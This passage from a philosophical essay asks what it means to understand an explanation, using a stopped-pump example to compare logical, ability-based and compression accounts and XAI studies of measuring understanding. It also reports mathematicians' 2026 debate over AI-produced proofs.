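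This fits the boy, who presumably couldn't tell faulty wiring from sound wiring. It also fits an operator who can repeat "the outlet valve was closed" but can't tell a closed valve from an open one. Because an ability isn't a formula, having it doesn't require accepting another premise, so Carroll's regress never starts. The account also allows for degrees, and we can test for the ability by showing people valves and asking which are closed.

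However, someone can recognize the parts of an explanation without seeing how they fit together. An inspector might be excellent at spotting full tanks, closed valves and stopped pumps without suspecting that the first two have anything to do with the third. We could also require him to recognize the connection, so that he can tell when a full tank and a closed valve stopped the pump and when a power failure did. But this is close to requiring that he can tell why the pump stopped, and that ability is what we wanted to explain.

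People also seem to grasp some properties that they can't recognize in any ordinary sense. A physicist can't see an electron and has to infer its presence from instruments, using a good deal of theory. If we count this inference as recognition, the ability to recognize a property already includes much of the reasoning that grasp was supposed to explain.

A common proof that there is no largest prime number begins by supposing that there is one. To follow the proof, a reader has to grasp what it would mean for a number to be the largest prime, but there are no examples for her to recognize. We could test whether she rejects every candidate, but someone who had only heard that the answer is always "no" would also pass.

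I think recognition is a reasonable account of what it takes to grasp the parts of an explanation, but a much less complete account of what it takes to grasp how those parts produce the result.

### The logic of knowing why

Some logicians have tried to build more of what understanding requires into the formal definition. Xu, Wang and Studer (2016), in *A Logic of Knowing Why*, begin with Jaakko Hintikka's analysis of questions such as "Who murdered Mary?" The person who asks this already knows that *someone* murdered Mary. She wants there to be someone of whom she knows that they did it. With K for "she knows that" and ∃x for "there is some x", the difference lies in the order of the symbols:

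- what she knows already: K∃x (x murdered Mary)
- what she wants: ∃x K(x murdered Mary)

Hintikka thought why-questions were an exception, but Xu and colleagues treat them like who-questions, with explanations in place of people. If t : φ means that t explains φ, then knowing why φ, which they write as Ky φ, is roughly ∃t K(t : φ).

To say when Ky φ is true, they use the standard models of knowledge, in which a person knows whatever is true in every situation she can't rule out. Ky φ is true for her if

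1. a single explanation t explains φ in every situation she can't rule out, and
2. φ is true in all those situations.

Suppose a model has three situations. The pump has stopped (s) in all three, and the first is the actual one.

| Situation | What explains the stop | Why that made the pump stop |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | t: the tank was full and the valve was closed | p: the controller's program cut the power |
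| w₂ | t: the tank was full and the valve was closed | q: a mechanical switch cut the power |
| w₃ | m: the motor was too hot | r: a heat-sensitive switch cut the power |

Tim has heard only that the pump stopped, so he can't rule out any of the three situations. He knows s, and he knows that s has some explanation. But t doesn't explain s in w₃, and m doesn't explain it in w₁ or w₂. No single explanation holds in all three, so he doesn't know why the pump stopped. When a colleague tells him that it was the tank and the valve, he can rule out w₃. Then t explains s in every remaining situation, so he knows why the pump stopped.

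The definition also gives the right result for the other people in the control room. Xu and colleagues distinguish a justification, which gives a reason to believe φ, from an explanation, which gives a reason why φ is so. They illustrate the difference with the flagpole, and Lena's warning light is another example. Hugo doesn't know why the pump stopped either. In these models nobody can rule out the actual situation, where the hot motor doesn't explain s. But in both cases, whoever builds the model has to enter the correct explanations first, because nobody can derive from the logic alone that the light is only a sign.

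Xu and colleagues present two sets of axioms and prove that each is sound and complete, meaning that the formulas derivable from the axioms are exactly those true in every model of the corresponding class. The two sets differ on whether people who know something always know why they know it. In both, knowing why something is true implies knowing that it is true, but people may know that a logical truth holds without knowing why.

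People can also know why φ and why ψ without knowing why both are true together. For example, quantum mechanics explains what happens at very small scales and general relativity explains what happens at very large ones, but having both theories doesn't give us a theory of everything.

One axiom, however, gives away the step that the Tortoise refused to take:

Ky(φ→ψ) → (Ky φ → Ky ψ)

If a explains φ→ψ and b explains φ, the model automatically contains a combined explanation, a·b, of ψ, even if the person hasn't combined them herself. These models also assume logical omniscience, so anyone who knows A and B knows Z, and the models can't represent the Tortoise. Luo, Studer and Dastani, by contrast, dropped the corresponding rule for justifications.

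### A second explanation

Once Tim has heard about the tank and the valve, he is like the boy after the fire, who could answer the first "why?" but not the next one. Wei (2024), in *Understanding and Explanation*, describes and extends an earlier logic, also by Wei, that deals with such cases by requiring a second explanation of why the first one explains. Understanding why φ, written Uy φ, is roughly

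∃t₁∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)) ∧ Kφ

As before, the same two explanations have to work in every situation the person can't rule out. In the pump model, Tim can't rule out w₁ or w₂. The full tank and closed valve explain the stop in both, but the explanation for why they do is p in w₁ and q in w₂. Ruth has examined the controller and can rule out everything except w₁.

| Person | Can't rule out | Knows that s (K s) | Knows why s (Ky s) | Understands why s (Uy s) |
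|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim, at first | w₁, w₂, w₃ | yes | no | no |
| Tim, after hearing the cause | w₁, w₂ | yes | yes | no |
| Ruth | w₁ | yes | yes | yes |

These are the results we want. But suppose Tim's colleague adds that the controller's program cut the power. This rules out w₂, and Tim now gets the same three answers as Ruth. He may still have no more idea how a program can cut the power than the boy has of how a wire can start a fire, in which case he has gained a second explanation without grasping the first.

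Adding more levels of explanation doesn't solve this. Wei's 2024 paper calls understanding minimal if it has one explanation, everyday if it has two, and demanding if it has more than two. If Tim doesn't see how the second explanation works, his colleague can tell him a third, but he can accept that on trust too, like the student who accepts every step of a proof on her teacher's word. As in the Tortoise's conversation with Achilles, each time someone fails to see a connection, he gets one more claim to accept.

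Wei's highest kind, ideal understanding, is more promising because the chain ends in an explanation that is self-evident and can't go any deeper. If an explanation is self-evident to Tim, he presumably sees it without further help. In the model, though, "self-evident" is a label on the explanation, and an explanation can have that label without being evident to Tim.

So a second explanation is another item a person can possess. It is still a useful sign of grasp, because people who can answer "But why would that stop the pump?" have usually understood more than people who can't. Asking this follow-up question would be a clearly better practical test than checking whether KB_E entails s.

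### Who understands better?

A later paper, *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026), gives each explanation a numerical grade instead of stacking explanations. A higher grade means the explanation meets a more demanding standard. The formula Uᵢⁿφ is true when agent i knows φ and a single explanation of at least grade n works in every situation i can't rule out. Level 1 is knowing why, level 2 is everyday understanding, and ideal understanding means reaching every level.

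An agent's degree of understanding is the highest level she reaches, or 0 if she reaches none. Wei writes "i understands why φ better than j" as (i≻j)φ, which is true when i's degree is higher than j's and j at least knows φ.

Wei's example is why the Earth orbits the sun. A child might have degree 1, a physics student 2 and a researcher 5 (the numbers are only for illustration). The researcher then understands it better than the student, the student better than the child, and the child better than a bystander who knows that the Earth orbits the sun but has no explanation.

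If the levels stop at some fixed number k, we can express the comparison without a special symbol. To say that i understands better than j, we say that j knows φ and that i reaches some level that j doesn't:

K_j φ ∧ [(Uᵢ¹φ ∧ ¬U_j¹φ) ∨ … ∨ (Uᵢᵏφ ∧ ¬U_jᵏφ)]

For each such k, Wei gives a complete set of axioms with ordinary finite proofs, and a machine can decide which formulas are valid.

Without a highest level, we do need the special symbol, and ordinary proofs are no longer enough. Consider this infinite list:

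- i understands why φ better than j.
- j reaches level 1.
- j reaches level 2.
- j reaches level 3, and so on forever.

Any finite part of the list can be true, because i can be one level above the highest level that part mentions for j. But the whole list can't be true, because j would reach every level and i could not be higher. An ordinary proof uses only finitely many premises, so it can't derive a contradiction from this list. Wei's full system therefore has a rule with infinitely many premises.

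These results describe how comparisons behave once we have the grades, but not which explanations deserve higher grades. Wei deliberately leaves that to whoever builds the model, and suggests that the grades might reflect how specific an explanation is, how well it fits with other knowledge, or how well it holds up when circumstances change. These criteria can favor different explanations. Kelp had no general way to rank the operator who knows the readings against the one who knows the rule. In Wei's logic, if both know that the pump stopped, either one ranks higher or they tie, depending on the grades.

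The new logic also restores an operation that the earlier ones left out. If a and b are explanations, a+b is available whenever either of them is. Wei recognizes the danger that someone who can't tell whether lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line started a forest fire could combine all four into one "explanation" that covers every possibility. To limit this, the logic gives a combined explanation a lower grade than either of its parts if both have positive grades.

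But this doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose t (the tank and valve) and m (the hot motor) both have grade 2. The rules then allow t+m to have grade 1, and t+m works in all three of the pump situations. So Tim would have minimal understanding of why the pump stopped, even before his colleague told him anything about the cause. We can avoid this by giving t+m grade 0, but the rules don't require us to.

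### Checking a proof

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas because a reader can have the whole proof in front of her and check each line. Xu and colleagues use Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of knowing that something is true without knowing why (K p ∧ ¬Ky p). Most people who have heard that Andrew Wiles proved the theorem are in this position.

In September 2026 mathematicians began arguing in public about whether such knowledge is enough. Howlett (2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, and mathematicians then spent years discussing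 and simplifying it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI will produce true-or-false answers so quickly that this process breaks down. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had already called human understanding the goal of mathematical research (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

Not everyone agreed with the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those, including many good ones, who want to understand in order to solve problems. He doesn't think either attitude is wrong.

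In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He thinks that machine-checked proofs will add to the tools mathematicians can use, and that understanding is partly a luxury. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the declaration that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers.

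They all distinguish having a proof from understanding it, but they disagree about how much the difference matters and what to do about it. Doğan says that mathematicians have all experienced the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. This is better evidence against the entailment criterion than most invented examples, since mathematicians have plenty of practice at both, but it doesn't show what the difference is.

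Someone who relies on a machine-checked proof has excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but she takes it on trust, as the boy took his father's word. It is harder to say what is missing when a reader has checked every line herself and still doesn't grasp why the theorem is true.

A story that Gowers tells about his childhood supplies an example. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the cubes and the differences between them, and then the differences between the differences:

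| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 6, 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6 |

He noticed that if you list the nth powers and repeatedly take the differences between neighbors, you always reach a row of the same number, n! (1 × 2 × … × n). At that point he had only a pattern. There are at least two ways to prove it for cubes.

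Each third difference has the form (n+3)³ − 3(n+2)³ + 3(n+1)³ − n³. When we multiply this out, the terms in n³, n² and n cancel, leaving 27 − 24 + 3 = 6.

The difference (n+1)³ − n³ is 3n² plus lower powers of n. In general, taking differences lowers the highest power by one and multiplies its coefficient by the old power. The leading term therefore goes from n³ to 3n², then 6n, and then 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1.

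Both proofs rely on the same rules of algebra, so the entailment criterion doesn't distinguish between their readers. Boghossian's account of inference doesn't either, because someone who multiplies everything out performs each inference herself and takes each line to support the next. She does everything the Tortoise refused to do, but the cancellation may still look like a coincidence to her. She can also recognize cubes and differences, so it is hard to say what she lacks on Strevens's account, unless she also has to recognize the pattern behind the cancellation.

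Wei's second explanation comes closer. The second proof explains why the first one works, because each round of differences removes one power of n. But a reader could check the second proof line by line, or memorize it, without noticing that the same argument works for powers other than cubes. That reader would have to calculate again to find out what happens with fourth powers, while one who had noticed could say immediately that the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24.

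## Can a person who passes the test apply what they know?

Ruth, who has read the dials and knows the controller's rule, could restart the pump by opening the outlet valve. But nothing in her three beliefs, {f, v, f∧v→s}, tells her so. To imagine the valve open, she has to replace v with ¬v, which leaves

{f, ¬v, f∧v→s}

All three formulas are true in two rows of the truth table, one where the pump has stopped and one where it is running, so the set entails neither s nor ¬s. By the entailment criterion, Ruth understands that the pump stops, but she can't say whether opening the valve would start it again.

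She would do worse if she had also stored s as a separate belief. An open valve doesn't contradict s, so a revision that removes as little as possible would keep s. She would then wrongly conclude that the pump would stay off.

### New cases

We could make the test harder by adding new cases. For each case c, we revise KB_E to fit and check whether the result entails the right answer, a_c. With ∗ for revision, the person passes if

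KB_E ∗ c ⊨ a_c for every case c in the range

Suppose the controller stops the pump if the tank is full (f) and the valve is closed (v), or if the motor is hot (h), and otherwise lets it run. Three operators all believe that the tank is full, the valve is closed and the motor is not hot (f, v and ¬h), but each has learned a different rule. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if".

| What changes | Right answer | Rule: f∧v→s | Rule: f∧v↔s | Rule: (f∧v)∨h↔s |
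|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve opens | runs | no answer | runs | runs |
| The tank drains | runs | no answer | runs | runs |
| The valve opens and the motor overheats | stops | no answer | runs | stops |
| Only the motor overheats | stops | stops | stops | stops |

Before anything changes, all three sets of beliefs entail s, so the original criterion doesn't distinguish between these operators. The new cases do.

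Questions about hypothetical changes can also reveal a gap in Lena's understanding. She infers from the warning light that the pump has stopped. Suppose she believes that the light is on if and only if the pump has stopped, and someone unscrews the bulb while the pump is still stopped. If she keeps her rule, her revised beliefs entail that the pump is running, which is false. Purely logical tests couldn't reveal this mistake, but this test can because it compares her answers with what happens in the plant.

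However, the harder test still measures what a person's beliefs entail. An engineer with a neural network's weights passes it perfectly, even if she can't predict any of the network's outputs without running it.

The third pump operator may likewise fail to work out the right answer, even though her beliefs entail it in all four cases. To conclude that the pump runs when the valve opens, she has to reason that if the pump stopped, either the tank would be full and the valve closed or the motor would be hot, and that neither is true. This inference is modus tollens, which many people fail to make.

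### Being able to explain

Some philosophers therefore define understanding partly by what a person can do. For Alison Hills, someone who understands why a fact is so has the connection between the fact and its reason under her control. If Ruth understands why the pump stopped, she can

- follow someone else's explanation of why it stopped
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that the pump stops when she learns that the tank is full and the valve is closed
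- pick out the tank and the valve as the reason when she learns that the pump has stopped
- draw such conclusions and give such reasons in similar cases, such as a second pump with a slightly different rule.

The third ability comes closest to the entailment criterion, but it requires Ruth to draw the conclusion herself, which Carroll's Tortoise never did. Tim might repeat his colleague's explanation word for word and still not know what to do with the second pump.

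It is hard to say how similar the new cases have to be. If they may differ only in the time of day, Tim could pass by repeating himself, but if they include any pump with any controller, Ruth would have to be an engineer to pass.

Newman (2014), in *EMU and inference*, uses an explanation of how planes fly to separate three levels of ability. Air moves faster over the curved top of a wing than along its flat bottom, so the pressure is greater underneath, and this difference makes flight possible.

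Newman imagines giving this explanation to his four-year-old daughter. She knows the words, memorizes the sentences and believes them because she trusts him, but she can't answer when he asks how a hang-glider stays up. His philosophy students see that a hang-glider works on the same principle, though they can't say what would happen if the wing were twice as large. Students who have taken enough physics can calculate that too.

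He calls these levels semantic ability, comprehension ability and problem-solving ability. He thinks comprehension is enough for understanding an explanation, and that Stephen Grimm and the philosopher of science Henk de Regt ask too much when they require problem-solving.

The border between comprehension and problem-solving isn't clear, though. In a second example, students learn to derive "if A, then not B" from "not both A and B". A student who comprehends the derivation sees that the two sentences have the same truth table but can't yet use the rules on other problems. So comprehension extends to new cases in the plane example but not in the logic example. We can't tell from these examples whether Ruth has to know what happens when the valve opens.

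### Rules that set off other rules

To explain what his daughter lacks, Newman models the mind as a collection of if–then rules. Suppose an operator has two of them:

- If the tank is full and the valve is closed, the controller cuts the power.
- If the power is off, the pump stops.

A person can have two rules without the first ever bringing the second to mind. Newman calls rules coupled when one activates another. A person *knows* an explanation when the rules that represent its content are active, and *understands* it when correct inference rules couple them.

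People acquire these inference rules by generalizing from examples and adding exceptions when a generalization fails. A rule strengthens when its predictions come true and weakens when they don't. This would explain why students usually need several examples before they can use a principle. This account also avoids the Tortoise's regress, because coupling isn't another belief.

Newman has more trouble distinguishing a reason from a sign. Khalifa, in *EMU Defended*, points out that inferring a flagpole's height from its shadow can also follow a correct inference rule. Newman's answer to the flagpole problem is that thinking of a flagpole brings up ideas such as "nation" and "patriotism", which direct us to the intentions of the people who put it up. But this works only for someone who already associates flagpoles with the right causes, and Lena associates the pump with a light.

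### Skill in using a theory

De Regt is concerned with scientists and their theories. As Newman describes the view, a person understands a phenomenon if she can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to her, which means roughly that she is able to use the theory. De Regt's example is a student who has memorized Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and has all the background conditions available. The student still can't use them to explain why jets fly.

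Whether a theory is intelligible therefore depends on who is using it. Two operators might have the same formulas in their knowledge bases, written on the same wiring diagram. One glances at the diagram and sees that opening the valve will restart the pump, while the other has to write out a truth table to work this out. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* cites case studies by de Regt in which the hallmark of understanding is often the ability to make good qualitative predictions without exact calculation. By that standard, only the first operator understands the diagram well.

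Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, would require skills, not just abilities. Skills can be learned and are specific to particular tasks, and a person has to be responsible for having them. This would exclude someone who restarts the pump reliably only because the right button happens to be nearest the door.

### Remembering a little and rebuilding the rest

A person can also get every new case right by memorizing the answers. The tank, valve and motor have eight combinations of states. One operator has memorized what the pump does in each. Another remembers only that the pump stops if the tank is full and the valve is closed, or if the motor is hot. The eight memorized answers together are logically equivalent to this rule, so no test of entailment can distinguish the two operators.

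On Wilkenfeld's account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation. The representation has to come with a process for getting that information from it, and the context determines what kind of information is useful. The operator with one rule gets the same eight answers from a much shorter representation, so she understands the pump better.

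Wilkenfeld illustrates the idea with a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire proof for an exam so he could write it out as quickly as possible. If he had forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician might not have memorized the proof, but she could rebuild it from a few essential points and a general knowledge of how such proofs go.

The account also deals with the file of weights, because the process for unpacking it has to be the person's own. Wilkenfeld thinks someone who knows only which button starts a prediction program doesn't understand much. A scientist whose computer has just frozen may still understand a great deal, since she knows what kind of result to expect and how to use the computer to get an exact one.

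Cora's two contradictory beliefs entail everything, so she would count as compressing information extremely well. Wilkenfeld notes this problem in a footnote and adds that the representation must not generate too much false information.

### The shadow of a model

A shorter description doesn't always reflect better understanding of the subject. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler used the records to find three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could have rewritten them in shorthand. Both would have compressed the records, but the stenographer would have learned only about the notation.

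They therefore revise Wilkenfeld's view. They argue that understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another, which lets a person predict what will happen. A good model also shortens her description of the data, because she doesn't have to store separately what she can predict. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding, not understanding itself.

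In their notation, a model M compresses some data D if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the raw data, L(M) the length of the model, and L(D|M) the length of whatever still has to be recorded once we have the model.

Suppose a log records the state of the tank, valve, motor and pump every minute for 1,000 minutes. At one bit per state, the log takes 4,000 bits. Someone who has the rule can leave out the pump and work out its state from the other three. If the rule takes 100 bits to write down, the total falls to 3,100. If the rule fails in ten of those minutes, she also has to record which ones, at about ten bits each, and the total is about 3,200.

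If the log also records the warning light, Lena can leave out the pump too, by copying its state from the light, and her rule is shorter. On ordinary days, her model compresses and predicts at least as well as Ruth's. It does worse only if the log includes days when someone has unscrewed the bulb. Queloz and Beckmann count the ability to answer what-if questions as an important sign of understanding, and Lena's case suggests that prediction from ordinary data can't replace that ability.

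The shortest model isn't always the most useful either. Logicians can define every connective in terms of one, ↑, which means "not both". This makes the vocabulary smaller, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), which few people would want to use for reasoning.

Queloz and Beckmann also think people prefer simple principles for social reasons. We need to show others quickly that they can rely on us, and to pass on what we know. A system trained only to predict accurately does not have these needs, so it can end up with a model that works well but is too complicated for anyone to follow.

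### Are abilities only signs?

If understanding is a mental model, then explaining, predicting and answering what-if questions are evidence of it. Queloz and Beckmann stress that this evidence is fallible. A student can get full marks by memorizing the answers, and two people with the same record of success may do very differently on the next problem.

Khalifa also denies that understanding requires any special ability, but for a different reason. He argues that understanding why something is so takes only the reliable abilities involved in knowing a correct explanation of it, including the ability to tell it apart from incorrect ones. On this view, Newman's students understand more than his daughter because they know more facts. They know that a difference in pressure also explains why hang-gliders fly, and they may know more about how the wing's properties produce the lift. Emily Sullivan,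 in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, similarly argues that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same kind of cognitive abilities as ordinary knowledge of facts, not the practical abilities involved in know-how.

It's hard to explain the difference by facts alone, because a student may never have thought about hang-gliders until Newman mentions them. If we say she already knew why they fly, we credit her with a conclusion she hadn't drawn, which is the problem of logical omniscience again. If she works it out on the spot, we still have to explain why she can and the daughter can't. Knowing more facts might be part of the explanation, but the student also has to put them together.

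Knowing a fact takes ability too. Tim needed his hearing, and some judgment about whom to trust, to learn from his colleague why the pump stopped. But he had those abilities beforehand, and learning the reason didn't make him any better at working out what the pump would do next.

Khalifa's reply doesn't successfully defend the entailment criterion. If knowing an explanation already involves reliable abilities, a set of formulas doesn't include them. Even if abilities are only signs of understanding, an examiner has little else to judge by.

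### Knowing that and knowing how

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish two results of a successful explanation. Comprehension is knowing *that* something is so, and "enabledness" is knowing *how* to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep.

The example is a short computer program that prints the song "99 Bottles". It uses a while-loop, which repeats a block of instructions as long as a condition holds. Here, the condition is that the number of bottles is greater than zero. The last column shows the same distinctions for the pump.

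| Form of understanding | The program | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow comprehension | It prints the song and repeats the indented lines while there are bottles left. | It stops when the tank is full and the valve is closed. |
| Deep comprehension | The loop changes the very number that its condition depends on, and at the end it prints "1 bottles". | The rule includes the valve because a full tank is no problem while water can flow out. |
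| Shallow enabledness | Make the song start at 77 bottles. | Restart the pump by opening the valve. |
| Deep enabledness | Correct "1 bottles" by rearranging lines and combining several loops. | Change the rule so that the controller can manage two tanks. |

The entailment criterion is at best a test of comprehension. Someone who meets it may be unable to do anything listed in the last two rows of the table.

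Being able to act isn't enough for comprehension either. Native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly but may not be able to explain the difference. An operator with a card that reads "If the pump stops, open the valve" can often restart the pump without knowing why this works. Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to develop together, because complex actions usually require some comprehension.

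### A formula for a good explanation

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, try to combine several ideas of understanding in one number. They define the effectiveness of an explanation as the explainee's understanding afterwards minus her understanding before. Her understanding, κ, is a product of five factors. In simplified notation,

κ = r · c · g · u · m

- r is 1 if she reports that she understands and 0 if she doesn't.
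- c is higher the more compactly she stores what she knows about the subject.
- g is higher the more of this information she also uses to represent other things.
- u is her score on a set of fair tests, with more weight on the simpler ones.
- m is the share of the information about the subject that she has.

The definition of a fair test is the most useful part. An ideal reasoner must be able to get full marks if it has both the facts about the subject and the explainee's background knowledge, but must score nothing with only one of them. "Restart the pump" could be a fair test for an operator who already knows which wheel turns the outlet valve, because she also needs to know how the controller uses the valve. "Repeat the controller's rule" isn't a fair test, because she could do it without any background knowledge. The definition would exclude pure memory questions, which made up much of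 the quiz in the study of DR-Arg.

As an illustration, suppose an operator starts with no understanding, and after an explanation c is 0.8, g and u are both 0.5, and m is 0.9. If she reports that she understands, κ is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the explanation's effectiveness is also 0.18. If she does equally well on the same tests but, out of modesty, denies that she understands, both κ and the explanation's effectiveness are 0.

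It seems wrong to give her opinion of herself so much influence on the score. Multiplying the factors prevents overconfident people from scoring well when they know nothing, since m is then 0, but it also means a single low factor can pull down the whole score even when the others are high. Nobody can calculate the exact score either. Cope and McBurney acknowledge that the measure of information and the ideal reasoner are both uncomputable, and that researchers would have to find substitutes.

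### What people feel and what they can do

Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) measured felt understanding, comprehension and enabledness separately in people who had learned about a topic from a chatbot (*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*).

Each participant talked for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, about the board game Quarto, the human sleep cycle or the formation of black holes. The model had a short instruction to act as an explainer in one group, and detailed instructions to keep checking what the person understood and adapt its explanations in the other. The analysis included 277 of the 300 people who finished.

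Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. Afterwards they also answered 14 comprehension questions and 5 enabledness questions.

| Topic | Instructions to the model | Felt understanding afterwards | Comprehension | Enabledness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarto | short | 3.8 | 73.3% | 59.6% |
| Quarto | detailed | 4.0 | 73.9% | 66.1% |
| Sleep | short | 3.9 | 75.7% | 65.1% |
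| Sleep | detailed | 3.8 | 74.5% | 68.7% |
| Black holes | short | 3.5 | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Black holes | detailed | 3.7 | 75.2% | 73.6% |
| All topics | short | 3.7 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| All topics | detailed | 3.8 | 74.6% | 69.5% |

Felt understanding rose by 1.3 points in both groups, from 2.4 with the short instructions and from 2.5 with the detailed ones. We can't tell how much of this rise reflected a real gain in understanding, because Fichtel and colleagues gave the comprehension and enabledness questions only at the end, so that participants wouldn't learn from them. Some participants may have already known a good deal about sleep, and no group took the tests without talking to the model.

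With the detailed instructions, participants asked more questions (9.3 on average, compared with 8.2) and rated the model as more cooperative in building the explanation with them, but the two groups' test scores were about the same. Judging the two versions by the participants' experience would therefore have favored the detailed instructions, despite the similar scores.

Across topics, too, felt understanding didn't match tested understanding. People who learned about black holes felt they understood least, yet they had the highest enabledness scores. People who learned Quarto felt fairly confident but had the lowest. This is only suggestive, because each topic had its own questions and those on Quarto may have been harder. People who learned Quarto also did noticeably better at comprehension than at enabledness. Knowing the rules of a board game is probably easier than finding a good move,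 just as knowing the controller's rule is easier than finding out why the pump won't start.

Among people whose model had the detailed instructions, those who explained more themselves tended to score somewhat higher on the comprehension questions. Explaining may have helped them learn, as earlier research on self-explanation suggests, or people who already understood more may have had more to explain.

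### Predicting what a system will do

A more direct test for an AI system is to explain one of its decisions to people and then have them predict its decisions on other inputs. These can be inputs they haven't seen or versions of the original with one detail changed. Newman reports that Grimm treats a similar ability as part of understanding, the ability to anticipate how a change in one factor would change another.

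The pump stops in five of the eight combinations of tank, valve and motor, so someone who always answers "it stops" scores 62.5% without knowing anything about the pump. One remedy is to pair cases that differ in a single detail and have different answers, and to give credit only when both predictions are right. For instance, with a full tank and a cool motor, the pump stops if the valve is closed and runs if it is open. Someone who always answers "it stops" then scores zero, and someone who flips a coin for each case gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

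People should also make predictions before they get the explanation, so that researchers can see what it added. The cases should include some in which a usual sign no longer accompanies the real cause, as when somebody breaks Lena's warning light.

A perfect score on such a test shows only that a person can predict, and she might have memorized a table of the right answers. Memorization becomes a less likely explanation if she has seen only a few examples and gets many new cases right. Wilkenfeld's idea has a practical advantage here, because it gives us a reason to compare how much a person can work out with how much we had to tell her.

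### Understanding for a purpose

No single list of abilities suits everyone who deals with the pump. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, a proposal from November 2026, suggest that engineers write down what people need to understand as a requirement, as they would for speed or safety. The requirement should specify

- who has to understand
- what they have to understand, and how deeply
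- why they need to
- which aids they may use
- what would count as evidence, if anyone is going to assess them
- how much time and money to spend on it
- when the requirement should change, and who may change it.

They distinguish four purposes. Here is how these might look at the pump:

| Purpose | Who | What she should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acting effectively | a maintenance engineer | find the fault that stopped the pump and justify a repair from the logs |
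| Deciding what to pursue | the owner of the plant | explain how trying out other settings changed her priorities |
| Governing together | a member of a safety committee | separate the evidence about overflows from disagreements about acceptable risk |
| Understanding for its own sake | a curious visitor | explore how the controller works, with no exam |

The aids a test permits can change its result. Zhu and colleagues cite one study in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another in which a structured AI tutor helped people learn. An operator doesn't need to remember the rule if the manual is always beside her, but she probably does if she has to act during a power cut.

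In one of their examples, a material for storing energy works well enough within its approved limits, but two explanations of why it degrades both fit the data. The operators need to apply the limits and recognize when to call a specialist. The scientists need to see why the data don't favor either explanation and what observation would favor one over the other. A scientist who can do this has understood something important about the material, although her beliefs entail neither explanation. She would fail the entailment criterion for both explanations, while a colleague who had simply picked one would pass for that one.

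Zhu and colleagues worked through two invented cases and didn't measure whether their approach improves anyone's understanding. Their list is still useful for deciding what to test. The night operator might need only a card that reads "If the pump stops and the motor is cool, open the outlet valve; if that doesn't work, call the engineer." She would have to predict what the pump would do in cases the card doesn't cover before anyone let her rewrite the controller's rule.
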